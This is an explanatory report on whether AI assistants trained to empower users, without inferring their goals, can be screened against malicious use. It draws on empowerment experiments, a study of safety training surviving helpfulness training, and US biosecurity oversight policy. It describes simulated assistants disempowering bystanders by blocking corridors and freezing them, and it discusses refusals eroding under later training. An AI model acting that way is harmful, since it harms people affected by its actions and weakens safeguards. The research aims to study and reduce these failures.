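These figures depend on what the user could do without the assistant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that anyone who claims an assistant amplifies a user's abilities has to compare them with an explicit baseline. For example, a burglar who can already pick all the locks gains nothing from either kind of key.

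### What a request reveals

Instead of withholding the master key from everyone, the operator could try to withhold it only from thieves. That requires evidence about who is asking. The *likelihood ratio* of a signal is how many times more often it comes from malicious users than from harmless ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

Suppose 1 user in 100,000 is malicious, or 10 in a million. The table compares two signals using illustrative figures.

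| | Request for a specific harmful thing | Request for a general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious users who send it | 90% | 60% |
| Harmless users who send it | 0.1% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio | 900 | 1.5 |
| Malicious users flagged, out of 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Harmless users flagged, out of 999,990 | about 1,000 | about 400,000 |
| Malicious share of those flagged | about 1 in 110 | about 1 in 67,000 |

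Even the strong signal flags about 110 harmless people for each malicious one. If refusals did much damage, the signal would be a poor basis for automatic refusal, but staff could look into a thousand cases. The weak signal is close to useless. Matching one signal with a ratio of 900 would take 17 independent signals of that strength, and successive requests in the same project are rarely independent.

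Operators might still withhold a very dangerous capability from everyone, even if only 1 in 67,000 people who ask for it means harm. But they would be judging the capability rather than the user, and all the harmless users would lose access too.

Requests for general capabilities have low likelihood ratios because people with very different aims need the same means. Advocates use this same fact to argue for empowerment. One of their essays, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, acknowledges the drawback for advanced AI systems. If all goals lead to the same intermediate steps, observers cannot tell an altruistic system from a selfish one from words and deeds alone. The point applies by analogy to human users. For example, a nurse and a thief might ask for a master key in the same words.

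### What indifference adds to the problem

An assistant can fail to screen out a malicious user for at least three reasons: nothing in the system estimates the user's purpose, the request contains little evidence of it, or the harm happens later and somewhere else. Goal-indifferent training directly causes only the first.

Heitzig and Potham designed their robot to form no beliefs about anyone's actual goals, and the assistant in Yang and colleagues' experiments does not observe those goals either. An operator who wanted warnings about suspicious goals would have to build a separate component for that. An assistant that infers goals would already do some of that work.

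Requests contain little evidence of what the user intends, which is a problem for every assistant, however its developers trained it, and would be for a human locksmith too. Indifference to goals makes screening harder indirectly, because training an assistant to empower users favours general tools over narrow help, and requests for general tools contain the least evidence of intent.

Leaving the user in charge protects their autonomy, but it is also part of the reason that harm happens later and elsewhere, and it removes some of the evidence a screener would want. In Du and colleagues' hallway, a robot that carries the person to the far end is present when they arrive, while a robot that clears the path may have left by then. Ellis and colleagues' assistant similarly stops where the programmer has a real decision to make, which is often where the program's purpose becomes clear. The assistant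 can use the programmer's next line for later suggestions because it appears in the file, but it usually can't see what happens when someone runs the finished program. By contrast, an agent that carried out a whole burglary or cyberattack on instruction would leave a record of every step.

Indifference therefore makes screening somewhat harder, but most of the difficulty comes from offering general capabilities to strangers. A company that trained an assistant to follow instructions and gave it the same tools would face nearly the same problem.

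### Would inferring the goal help?

Goal inference would give an empowerment assistant the estimate of the user's goal that it lacks. But the assistant would still need a reason to treat bad goals differently from good ones, and without one, it might serve bad goals better than it does now. In the block-moving task, an assistant with a short, correct list of goals got the person out in about half as many steps as the empowerment assistant, and it would presumably have been just as fast for a person with a bad goal.

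Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make a similar argument about artificial general intelligence, meaning hypothetical future AI that surpasses people in virtually every cognitive ability. Such a system, if aligned with its user, pursues the user's goals, including malicious ones. A system that did not reliably do what its user wanted would be hard to use for any long plan, harmful or not. Better alignment with users can therefore increase the risk of misuse even as it reduces the risk that the system acts against everyone.

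Alignment can be static, where the system's goals match the user's at present, or dynamic, where they keep matching as the user's goals change. Dynamic alignment permits more sophisticated misuse because the user can revise the plan along the way. A goal-indifferent assistant has some of the same flexibility without tracking the user's goals, since help that suits every goal still suits a new one.

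Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument does not apply to a system aligned with everyone whose interests count, rather than with one user, because it would have no reason to serve that user at the others' expense. They also argue that current methods, which train models on people's ratings, have opposing effects on misuse. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes dangerous information more useful to whoever asks for it, while training for harmlessness counteracts this. They did not run an experiment to measure the net effect. Alignment training also makes models better at filling in the unstated parts of a request, as *AI Agents and the Law* observes, and that skill would help a malicious user as well as a harmless one.

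A proposal from Heitzig and Potham shows that a robot can infer people's goals without judging them. They suggest a middle ground in which the robot starts out ignorant of people's goals and gradually learns them, weighting each goal by its current probability. In the example of the 16 rooms, suppose the person has a guaranteed way into each. At first, every room has a weight of 1/16, and withholding access to the medicine room lowers the person's measured power by 0.09 bits. If the robot becomes 90% sure that the person wants the medicine, only 10% of the weight remains on the other rooms, so withholding access now lowers it by −log2 0.1, or 3.32 bits. The stronger the evidence of theft, the more this part of the objective favours opening the door. Heitzig and Potham's full objective also includes what the medicine's owner could lose, which may favour keeping it shut.

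If the designer of a goal-inferring assistant lists only respectable goals for it to consider, it will attribute one of them to a thief. Even with a complete list, the thief's behaviour may fit an innocent goal. The main advantage of goal inference is that it estimates how likely each goal is, but someone still has to write a rule that uses the estimate, such as "refuse if theft is more than 50% likely".

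Effective empowerment complicates the contrast because it depends on what people do. If only 1 user in 100,000 ever enters the medicine room and the rest are spread evenly over the other 15 rooms, withholding the medicine room reduces effective empowerment by less than 0.0002 bits on average, compared with 0.09 bits under the original measure. An assistant trained on ordinary users' behaviour would lose almost nothing by obeying a ban on something those users never do.

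Effective empowerment depends on a person's behaviour but not on their purpose. Someone who always does the same thing has none, whether they always perform surgery or always steal. But Myers and colleagues' method requires the assistant to observe what the human does, so an operator using it would already be collecting some of the data that a separate monitor needs.

### Can the refusals come from somewhere else?

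A monitor could judge users' purposes even if the assistant did not. It might be another model that reads the conversation, or a classifier that reads the assistant's internal activity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the second technique, called probing, in which researchers train a classifier to detect what information a network represents internally. If a coding model has learned to represent what a program is for, a probe might recover that information. Either kind of monitor could provide the estimate of purpose that the assistant lacks, but it would have to work from the same requests.

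Developers could also train the assistant itself to be careful, before or after the empowerment training. But later training for usefulness could wear that caution away. Plaut (2026) tested something close to this in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, though not with an empowerment objective.

Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an agent works with simulated tools. One language model plays the agent, another simulates the results of its actions, and a third scores each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. A typical task asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without giving the new dose. One model overwrote the prescription with a guessed dose, which earned 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, the same model requested the missing dose.

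The experiment had these steps:

1. Plaut ran 27 models on all the tasks, which produced 3,888 runs, and had two of those models score every run.
2. From these runs he built pairs in which one attempt at a task scored at least 2 points higher than another, with separate sets for safety and for helpfulness.
3. He trained four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on such pairs, using a method that shifts a model towards the better attempt in each pair. Some models trained on safety alone, some on helpfulness alone, and some on one and then the other.
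4. He tested them on the 72 tasks he had kept out of training. The model that scored the tests was never the one whose scores had guided the training.

Plaut had expected the original models to behave safely and helpfulness training to spoil this. Instead, the original models did badly on safety from the start, with averages between about 1.4 and 1.7, because they tended to act at the first opportunity. He therefore gave them safety training first, then helpfulness training, and measured how much of the improvement survived:

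persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

A value of 0 would mean that helpfulness training had erased the gain in safety, and a value of 1 that it had done no damage. The average was 0.84, and individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When the order was reversed and safety training came second, only about 4% to 11% of the gain in helpfulness survived.

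This is encouraging for anyone who wants to combine caution with empowerment, but the evidence is indirect. Most ToolEmu tasks are legitimate requests that call for care, so the result is mainly about whether agents check before acting rather than whether they refuse criminals. Earlier studies that Plaut cites found that further training could erode refusals even when the new examples were harmless. Plaut's own study covers one benchmark, one training method and four small models, and he could not rule out that his helpfulness training was too weak to change much.

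Across all the training methods, models that became safer also became less helpful (linear fit, *R*² = 0.77). Training for both qualities at once did not remove the trade-off, even though the training data included runs that were both safe and helpful. For example, an agent could look up missing information before acting.

### What the developers of these methods said about risk

The researchers who proposed empowerment for assistance have written little about malicious users. In their 2020 statement on broader impact, Du and colleagues call for safety procedures and strict certification before anyone applies the method in the real world. The dangers they name are physical failures in robots and privacy problems in software. They also present the focus on autonomy as a safeguard against assistants that are so helpful they become constricting.

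Myers and colleagues came closer in 2024 by asking whom an assistant should empower. They observe that a developer could easily adapt their method to serve one chosen individual, and they urge care because power has been unequally distributed in the past. But in the abuse they describe, the developer, not the user, turns the method against political opponents. In their 2025 ethics statement, Ellis and colleagues name only the risk of an assistant that empowers itself.

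None of the three statements addresses an ordinary user who asks for help with something harmful. That omission was reasonable for a landing game or a simulated kitchen, but it is harder to defend for language-model agents, which Ellis and colleagues expect to train in the same way. In 2026, Heitzig and Potham called for independent *red-teaming*, in which outsiders try to make their whole approach fail.

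Yang and colleagues' grid study is the closest thing to an experiment with a malicious user. It measures harm to a bystander, but its users were only trying to reach their own goals. The most capable assistant reduced the bystander's control in 96% of layouts when it inferred the user's goal and in 27% when it maximised the user's empowerment, so indifference to goals was not the more harmful design in that study.

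A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could use the same grid, give the user the goal of trapping the bystander, and compare how much each assistant helped. For language models, they could send matched harmless and harmful requests to the same model before and after empowerment training and count the refusals.

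## Can an objective protect other people without judging the user's goals?

An assistant could refuse some harmful help without forming any view of its user's goals if its objective also counted harm to other people. The objective would have to measure that harm and weigh it against the user's gain. The assistant would then treat a burglar and a locksmith alike, refusing either one when helping would harm someone else too much.

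### The person next to the user

Most experiments on empowerment pair one assistant with one person. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, added a second person whom the assistant is not trying to help. (They later revised the paper and retitled it *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.) To measure what happens to this bystander, they add up the bystander's empowerment over time, with a discount for the future, and call the total *J*. The bystander's loss is

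*D* = *J*(with a reference assistant) − *J*(with the trained assistant)

The reference might be an assistant that acts at random. If *D* is above zero, the trained assistant has *disempowered* the bystander.

A theorem in the revised version gives a condition under which this must happen. Suppose the assistant sometimes has an action, such as blocking a corridor, that raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least *d* bits. If the trained assistant takes such actions *m* more times than the reference does, and everything else it does restores at most *g* bits to the bystander, then *D* is at least *m* × *d* − *g*. For example, three extra blocked corridors at 0.5 bits each, with at most 1 bit restored, leave the bystander at least 0.5 bits worse off. The theorem is mostly arithmetic, because it assumes that the trained assistant takes the harmful actions more often,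 which only an experiment can test.

In the simulated grids, a user and a bystander each head for a goal square and score a point for reaching it. They can stand on the same square, so both can score. Blocks confine the user at the start, and only the assistant can move them. The first version of the paper tested four objectives in four hand-built grids, including Du and colleagues' spread shortcut and Franzmeyer and colleagues' count of reachable states. All four objectives disempowered the bystander in every grid.

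In one grid, the assistant shut the bystander in by pushing a block along a corridor and leaving it there. It would have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. In another grid, where the assistant could push blocks but not pull them back, it helped the user less and hurt the bystander about as much. A third assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more often as training went on, although its reward depended only on the user. Yang and colleagues made 110 variations of one of the grids by moving the goals, and the empowerment assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them.

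The researchers deliberately put a bottleneck in all of those grids, so 106 out of 110 is little evidence of how common the problem is. For the revised version, they generated 400 layouts with randomly placed walls. The user still started in a spot that blocks could close off, and the bystander started with a clear route.

The first version concluded that its results challenged the idea that goal-indifferent objectives are inherently safer than goal-directed ones, but it had not tested a goal-directed assistant. The revised version also adds that comparison. On the 400 layouts, the most capable goal-directed assistant had a 96% rate of disempowerment, compared with 27% for its empowerment counterpart. The researchers told the goal-directed assistant the goal, so its results show how goal inference would affect bystanders if it were always correct.

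The difference between the two rewards probably explains the gap. The empowerment assistant gets most of its possible reward from freeing the user, and after that, blocks and people further away hardly affect its reward. The goal-directed assistant gets more reward whenever the user arrives sooner or more reliably, so it benefits from anything that keeps one particular route clear, including a bystander being unable to move.

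This counts against the simple form of the worry about indifference, but none of these users is malicious, and the bystander is harmed as a side effect. If its user wanted to trap the bystander, a goal-directed assistant would work directly towards that.

The grids also leave out the usual form of misuse, in which the assistant gives the user an ability and the user later does harm with it. A user who cannot move blocks can do little to a bystander except stand in a doorway. A test with malicious users would therefore also have to give them tools. It would need little compute, since training one assistant in one grid takes about three minutes on a single graphics card.

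The measure of harm also has a weakness. Yang and colleagues estimate empowerment as if people moved at random. They call the result a lower bound on effective empowerment, but it can also be too high. For example, the wheelchair user who always pushes left would get 1 bit instead of none. The measure counts any room to move that the bystander loses, whether or not they would have used it. In the hand-built grids, the bystander's score could fall too, so the loss was sometimes practical.

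### Adding the bystander to the sum

The obvious fix is to reward the assistant for empowering the bystander as well as the user. Yang and colleagues predicted that this joint objective would not fully solve the problem, but it worked better than they expected. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest.

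Under these objectives, the user's average score across those layouts fell significantly and the bystander's rose. An earlier one-page abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), presented such objectives as a way to empower one person without harming another, and did not mention the loss to the user. In the layout that the full paper illustrates, both people still did much better than with a random assistant. The researchers leave open whether the user's lower score is a failure of assistance or is justified by someone else's freedom. They also doubt that the method would scale to many bystanders, because the assistant has to know what each of them can do.

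Simply adding up people's empowerment gives weak protection against a user who profits from harm, because each bit one person gains offsets a bit another loses. Suppose a user and a bystander have 3 bits each, and the user could reach 7 by taking away all of the bystander's options. The total would rise from 6 to 7, so an assistant maximizing the sum should help the user.

### Giving most weight to the people with least

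Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a way of adding people up that makes such trades much harder. Their 2026 paper derives nearly the same formula from a list of axioms. The calculation starts with single goals and builds up to everyone:

1. For each goal a person might have, the robot estimates *C*, the probability that the person would attain it, with a discount for delay.
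2. The person's power is *I* = log2 of the sum of *C*² over all the goals. Squaring rewards reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has 0 bits, because 4 × (1/2)² = 1.
3. Everyone's power together is *P* = −log2 of the sum over people of 2^(−*I*).

In step 3, 2^(−*I*) equals 1/*n* for someone who can choose freely among *n* goals and reach any one of them with certainty. This fraction is the person's deficit. A person with one attainable goal has a deficit of 1, a person with two has 0.5, and a person with a thousand has 0.001. The robot tries to keep the total deficit small.

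Giving more power to someone who is already very powerful therefore barely reduces the total deficit, and concentrating power lowers *P*. If two people have 3 bits each, the total deficit is 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25, and *P* is 2 bits. If one has 6 bits and the other has none, the deficit is 1/64 + 1, and *P* is slightly below zero. A plain sum gives 6 bits in both cases.

Heitzig and Potham chose this version because it protects a person's last choice. Going from two attainable goals to one raises someone's deficit by 0.5. Another person who already has at least two goals has a deficit of at most 0.5, and help can never reduce it to zero, so no gain to that one person can make up for the loss. Gains to several people can, however. If two other people with two goals each went up to five, their deficits would fall by 0.6 in total, and the robot would accept the trade. Raising ξ, an exponent in the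 general formula, strengthens the protection. With ξ at 1, as here, the loss outweighs any gain to one other person who starts with two goals. With ξ at 10, it outweighs any combined gain to 1,023 such people.

### When would the robot refuse?

The formula can yield a rule for risky help. Suppose a user and a bystander have 3 bits each. The robot can raise the user to 6 bits, but with probability *p* the user will then do something that reduces the bystander to 0. In Heitzig and Potham's 2026 version, nobody can have less than 0 bits, so 0 has to represent both death and a life without choices. To keep the arithmetic short, this example covers a single moment, with all the adjustable exponents after step 2 set to 1.

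| | User's deficit | Bystander's deficit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.250 |
| Help, no harm follows | 1/64 | 1/8 | 0.141 |
| Help, harm follows | 1/64 | 1 | 1.016 |

The expected total with help is 0.141 + 0.875*p*, which is below 0.25 only if *p* is below 12.5%. With a plain sum of bits, help would be worthwhile at any risk short of certainty. Even unlimited power for the user would raise the 12.5% limit only to 14.3%, because help can reduce the total by at most the user's deficit of 1/8.

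If the same act would take 1,000 bystanders from 3 bits each to 0 all at once, the harm is 1,000 times as large and the limit drops to 1 in 8,000. The limit also depends on how much power the user starts with. In each row below, the user gains three bits.

| User's power, before and after | Limit on *p*, one bystander at risk | Limit on *p*, 1,000 at risk together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 3 bits | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |
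| 1 → 4 bits | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 3 → 6 bits | 12.5% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 6 → 9 bits | 1.6% | 1 in 64,000 |

The robot tolerates far more risk to others when its user has little power. This follows from its aversion to inequality and is easy to defend when the user is harmless, but a powerless user with a grudge gets the same allowance. A designer can make the rule stricter by setting ξ to 2, which lowers the 12.5% limit to 1.6%. Heitzig and Potham's robot would change its behavior gradually around any of these limits, because it picks better actions more often but not every time.

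The papers discuss users who would hurt someone else only briefly. The main text of the 2025 version covers only self-harm, and predicts that the robot would provide the means only to someone it expected not to use them that way. The 2026 version adds a one-sentence prediction, without a formal analysis, that the robot would be even less willing to provide the means to harm others, because its objective penalizes inequality. In the example above, this prediction holds only if more than one bystander is at risk. With a single bystander, the limit is 12.5%, slightly looser than the 11.1% limit for self-harm, because a user who comes to harm also loses the gain.

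### Whose probability is it?

These limits are only as reliable as the robot's estimate of *p*. The robot models what people would do under each goal on its list, and because it does not estimate this user's goal, it averages over the list. In the 2025 version, it draws a new goal for everyone at each step because people may change their minds. So a user who has just spent an hour asking about a neighbour's alarm system and holiday dates gets the same *p* as anyone else in that position.

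The resulting rule applies to capabilities rather than to users. Suppose 1 user in 100,000 is malicious, and a malicious user would certainly succeed. For a user who goes from 3 bits to 6, the robot would withhold any ability that endangers more than 12,500 bystanders at once, even from honest users, and grant any ability that endangers fewer, even to malicious ones. If the robot could take account of a signal 900 times more common among malicious users, the chance that a user who showed it was malicious would rise to about 1 in 110, and the robot would refuse that user any ability that endangered more than about 14 people.

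*p* depends on how someone has written the list of goals, so it isn't really a fact about people in general either. If the list has 1,000 goals with equal weight and one of them is mass murder, the robot calculates a 1 in 1,000 chance that a user will attempt it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list is open to mistakes and manipulation, since a designer can split some goals into many variants and lump others together. They suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, which removes the designer's list, but *p* then depends on how many harmful states the robot's model of the world distinguishes.

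No experiment has tested how the formula treats conflicts between people. The only published trial, in the 2025 version, had one simulated person behind a locked door in a small grid. In all five runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way. With one person, *P* is that person's own power, so the part of the formula that protects others had no effect. The 2026 paper has no experiments and states that it did not investigate people's influence over one another's power.

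### Harm that the formula approves of

Counting everyone's power can also favour acts that most people would call wrong. Suppose the user has 8 attainable goals and a rich rival has 1,024. The robot could help the user take so much from the rival that the user ends up with 64 and the rival with 16. The total deficit falls from 0.126 to 0.078, so under this objective the robot should help, even though the rival is certain to lose 1,008 attainable goals and the user will gain 56.

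The anonymity axiom requires *P* to depend only on how much power people have, not on who has it or how they got it. Heitzig and Potham list redistribution among the likely effects and leave open whether it is undesirable. They also expect the robot to follow social norms, because norms help most people attain their goals. These norms might keep it from stealing, but how strongly they would restrain it is unknown.

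AI companies draw the line differently. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how language models respond to users who want to shift power, notes that Anthropic's policies prohibit helping with the *illegitimate* concentration of power. An election campaign and a coup may give the same person the same amount of power, so telling them apart requires judging the means used and whether the person is entitled to the power. Counting attainable goals doesn't capture either. The anonymity axiom is still useful here, because *PowerBench* also measures whether a model's help varies with the user's nationality or language, and a robot that followed the axiom would have no reason to discriminate.

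Sometimes people's interests conflict even though neither side means any harm. *Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on whether AI agents will serve their users or the platforms they act on, gives the example of the right to be forgotten. A person who has old information removed from search results gains some control over their life, and everyone who might have wanted to find or publish it loses a little. The formula can produce an answer only after someone decides whether "find out about this person's past" counts as one goal or many. The paper also concedes that empowering users is sometimes "dangerous on its own terms", as when a user is planning an attack, and leaves open how to settle such conflicts.

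### Putting goals back in

A designer who finds this too permissive could remove harmful goals from the list, so that gaining access to a poison no longer counts as an increase in power. The designer would then be judging users' goals, once and in advance. Removing goals also breaks one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, coverage, which requires every possible state of the world to satisfy at least one goal. The designer could restore coverage by adding a vague goal that covers the poison, such as "a chemical exists".

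Removing an outcome from the list does little to keep the robot from handing over general tools. Suppose a master key opens eight rooms, one of which holds someone else's medicine. If that room no longer counts, the key's value falls only from 1 bit to 0.91, and the robot still gives it to the user.

Editing the list of goals can also make the robot less careful. The list defines what counts as power, but the robot also uses it as the set of goals people might pursue when predicting what they will do to one another. If the list omits theft, the robot predicts that nobody will steal except by accident, so its estimate of *p* drops and it becomes more willing to help. A designer would need two lists, one of goals that deserve support and another of goals that people actually have.

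Weighting the goals is a milder version of the same repair, and it gives up neutrality, the axiom that all goals count equally. If the weights reflect approval, the designer judges the goals. If they reflect how common each goal is, the judgement depends on the data the designer used, and rare but legitimate goals get low weights, as murder does.

Heitzig and Potham's middle ground, in which the weights depend on the evidence about each person, combines empowerment with goal inference. Evidence of theft raises both the value of the medicine room to the user and the expected harm to the owner, and either effect can be larger. Suppose the owner has 8 attainable goals and would have 4 left without the medicine, and the weights are scaled so that a person who can enter all 16 rooms still has 4 bits. The total deficits are as follows, and lower is better.

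| | Room stays shut | Room opens |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence, all 16 rooms equally likely | 0.192 | 0.195 |
| Robot is 90% sure the person wants the medicine | 0.750 | 0.300 |

Without evidence of what the person wants, the robot keeps the room shut, though the choice is close. Once it is nearly sure that the person has come for the medicine, it opens the door. If losing the medicine would leave the owner with only one attainable goal, the robot keeps the room shut in both cases, so it resists this theft only when the owner would lose almost all of their attainable goals.

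The fault lies in using what the robot learns about the user both to measure power and to predict harm. A designer could keep the measure of power neutral and use that evidence only to predict harm. In the second row, the deficit would then be 0.192 with the room shut and 0.300 with it open, and the robot would refuse. The robot would estimate how likely theft is and count it as harmful because the owner loses options, without having to class theft as a bad goal. This design loses some of the appeal of indifference, since the robot now needs data about individuals, forms beliefs about them and can be wrong. Someone also has to decide what counts as evidence of a harmful plan, which in effect means writing a screening rule.

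Heitzig and Potham sketch another combination in an appendix. The assistant would infer and serve its user's goals, but only through actions that keep everyone's long-run power at least as high as it is today. That addresses the problem in the 400 grids, where the assistant that knew the user's goal caused most of the harm. In the worked example, it gives the same 12.5% limit. But unless the designer connects the two parts, the forecast used to protect other people would ignore what the assistant had inferred about its user's goals. Yang and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with the inference of general human goals or of social norms about appropriate behaviour. Society would then be the judge, to the extent that a model has learned its norms correctly and the norms agree with one another.

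### Should the AI be the judge?

A more radical proposal gives the judgement to the AI system. In the position paper *Intent-aligned AI Systems Must Optimize for Agency Preservation*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2024) argue that AI systems must do more than tell the truth and do what people intend, because people's intentions can be manipulated. A system could satisfy someone's wishes at every step while changing those wishes in ways that leave the person with less control over their own future. Mitelut and colleagues therefore want designers to make preserving people's long-term agency a separate aim, assessed by predicting how each interaction will affect that agency. They have also argued that AI systems should increasingly make these assessments themselves, because people are poorly equipped to notice that they are losing agency.

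The argument for preserving agency is mainly about what a system does to the person it serves. A malicious user is a different case, because the intention is the user's own and the harm falls on someone else. The argument also applies to this case if the system must preserve the agency of everyone it affects. A thief's request would then fail that requirement because of what it does to the victim, however clearly the thief intended it.

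This gives the system a worrying amount of authority. People knowingly give up options when they join an army or sign a long contract, and a system that put their future agency above their present intentions would have grounds to obstruct both. To protect victims, the system would also have to predict what the user will do with its help. It could not do this properly without estimating that particular user's purpose, and if it declined to, it would be back to giving every user the same *p*.

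## What did oversight of dual-use biology look for, and what did it miss?

An assistant that treats every user alike can still treat requests differently according to their content. Governments have mostly overseen biology this way. Reviewers examine the work and seldom try to judge which scientists mean harm. A case comes under review when it has a *trigger*, a feature such as a listed pathogen or a kind of experiment. The United States has issued five policies of this type since 2012, and their record is the longest available test of screening by content.

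The comparison with AI assistants is imperfect. Research rules guard against laboratory accidents as well as misuse, and the misuse they are meant to prevent would often come from a stranger who reads the published paper rather than from the well-meaning scientist who wrote it.

### Seven kinds of experiment

The American approach goes back to a 2004 report by the National Research Council, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after its chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink. In 2001 someone had posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. The same year, Australian scientists working on pest control reported that they had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Fink's committee wanted biologists to think about such results in advance, and it named seven "experiments of concern". These were experiments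 that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe harmful
- help a pathogen spread
- change which species it can infect
- help it escape diagnosis or detection
- help turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

Every item describes an effect rather than an organism, so the trigger would have covered microbes that nobody had yet discovered. The committee wanted local biosafety committees to apply it to experiments at the planning stage, and journals to check again before publication. It also asked for a national advisory board. The government created one, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, but did not require anyone to carry out the reviews. In 2007 the board proposed a system for the reviews, but four years later the government still had not adopted one.

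### Two papers on bird flu

By 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin had each produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. The work matched at least two of the seven kinds of experiment listed in the Fink report, but the dispute began only after the papers had been submitted to *Science* and *Nature*.

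In December 2011 the advisory board asked the journals to print the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Officials then struggled to share those details only with the scientists who needed them, and participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing in full. In March 2012 the board changed its advice after reviewing revised versions, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months.

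Scientists still disagree about whether such experiments are worth doing. CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research*, a news report on a federal audit, cites some sources who said the work had helped pandemic preparedness and drug development, and others who thought it could do little for vaccines or prediction. Either way, the board had only poor options, because it was too late to avoid the risk of creating the viruses, and reviewers and colleagues had already read the results. The list of concerns was adequate in this case, and someone applying it to the grant proposals could have asked for a different experiment, but nobody had that job.

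### Fifteen agents

The White House issued its first policy in March 2012, just as the board was changing its mind. Four more followed.

| Policy | Trigger | Who applies it | Stage | Who falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | One of 15 listed agents and toxins, plus one of seven listed effects | Federal funding agencies | Proposals and current projects | Other agents; work without federal money |
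| 2014 | The same two lists | The researcher, then a committee at the institution | Before and during the research | Other agents; institutions with no federal money for life sciences |
| 2017 | Work likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen | The funding agency, then a health department committee | After scientific review, before funding | Work without federal money; anything the agency does not refer |
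| 2024 | A longer list of agents plus nine effects; separately, enhanced pandemic pathogens | The researcher, then the institution and the funder | From proposal to completion | Work without federal money |
| 2026 | Any biological agent, plus one of seven effects and possible serious harm to society | The researcher, the institution, the funder and an independent body | From before the proposal onwards | Institutions with no federal money; most purely computational work |

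The 2012 policy combined a list of effects much like Fink's with a list of agents that included anthrax, Ebola and the deadlier bird flu viruses. If a project involved a listed agent and was likely to produce a listed effect, a reviewer judged whether someone could directly misapply the results to do serious harm. Checking for a listed agent takes almost no expertise, so an agency could quickly set aside nearly all of its projects and spend its time on the few that remained.

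The list was convenient, but it went out of date. It left out the coronavirus that causes SARS, which had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. The government did not replace the 15 names until the 2024 policy, after another coronavirus had caused a pandemic. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that "policy processes seldom move as quickly as advances in science and technology," although she also thought American policy had been adapting as threats emerged.

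The 2014 policy kept both lists and gave the first decision to the scientist running the project. This made sense because the scientist usually understands the work best. But a scientist who reports a project risks delaying it and losing the grant, and one who has never thought about misuse may not see anything to report.

### Three proposals

In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the government stopped funding *gain-of-function* experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. Such experiments give a pathogen new or stronger properties, and the government was concerned about those that might make these viruses deadlier or more contagious. The 2017 review process allowed the funding to resume. It covered research on any germ that fit the description "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning roughly one that could spread widely and make many people seriously ill,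 and that someone has made more contagious or virulent. In the *New York Times*, Zimmer and Mueller (2022) trace the process to the bird flu experiments.

Very few projects reached the health department's review. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an audit of the process. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reports that, according to the audit, the department had reviewed three proposals since 2017, all referred by NIH. The department's advice to the funding agency was not binding.

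Three might have been the right number, since few laboratories do this kind of work, but the auditors complained that nobody could tell. Agencies had to refer research that was "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* explains that GAO recommended the department develop a standard for that phrase. NIH, for example, had decided against referring a grant for work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan because nobody had shown those viruses could infect people, but a different official could have read the same phrase and sent the grant for review.

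Critics told Zimmer and Mueller that the evaluations took place largely in secret and did not cover research without government funding. The funding exemption became an issue in October 2022, when Boston University scientists posted a paper about a lab-made hybrid of two strains of the Covid virus. NIH asked whether the work should have gone through review. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and had not needed NIH's permission.

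The reviews may have been reasonable. A later GAO audit found that the department's procedures generally assess the pathogen, the proposed experiment and the plan for reducing the risks, and that agencies can refuse to fund work whose risks they cannot reduce. But the department does not always share key information about these reviews with the public, so outsiders have little basis for judging how well the reviews work. The known weaknesses are mostly in how projects are selected for review.

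### Replaced a day early

The 2024 policy, in the words of an NIH notice, "merges, revises, and supersedes" the earlier rules. It had one category for dangerous agents and another for enhanced pandemic pathogens, with stricter review for the second. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the policy would cover more experiments than the earlier rules, but fewer than a previous proposal that had alarmed many scientists. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's approach as too weak, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the new rules were clearer and more specific, and gave them an A minus. He regretted that the public would still not get detailed information about the risky projects.

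The policy left researchers to decide first whether their project fell into either category. According to The Dispatch, those who concluded that it did had to notify the agency funding it, which then worked with them on a plan to limit the risks.

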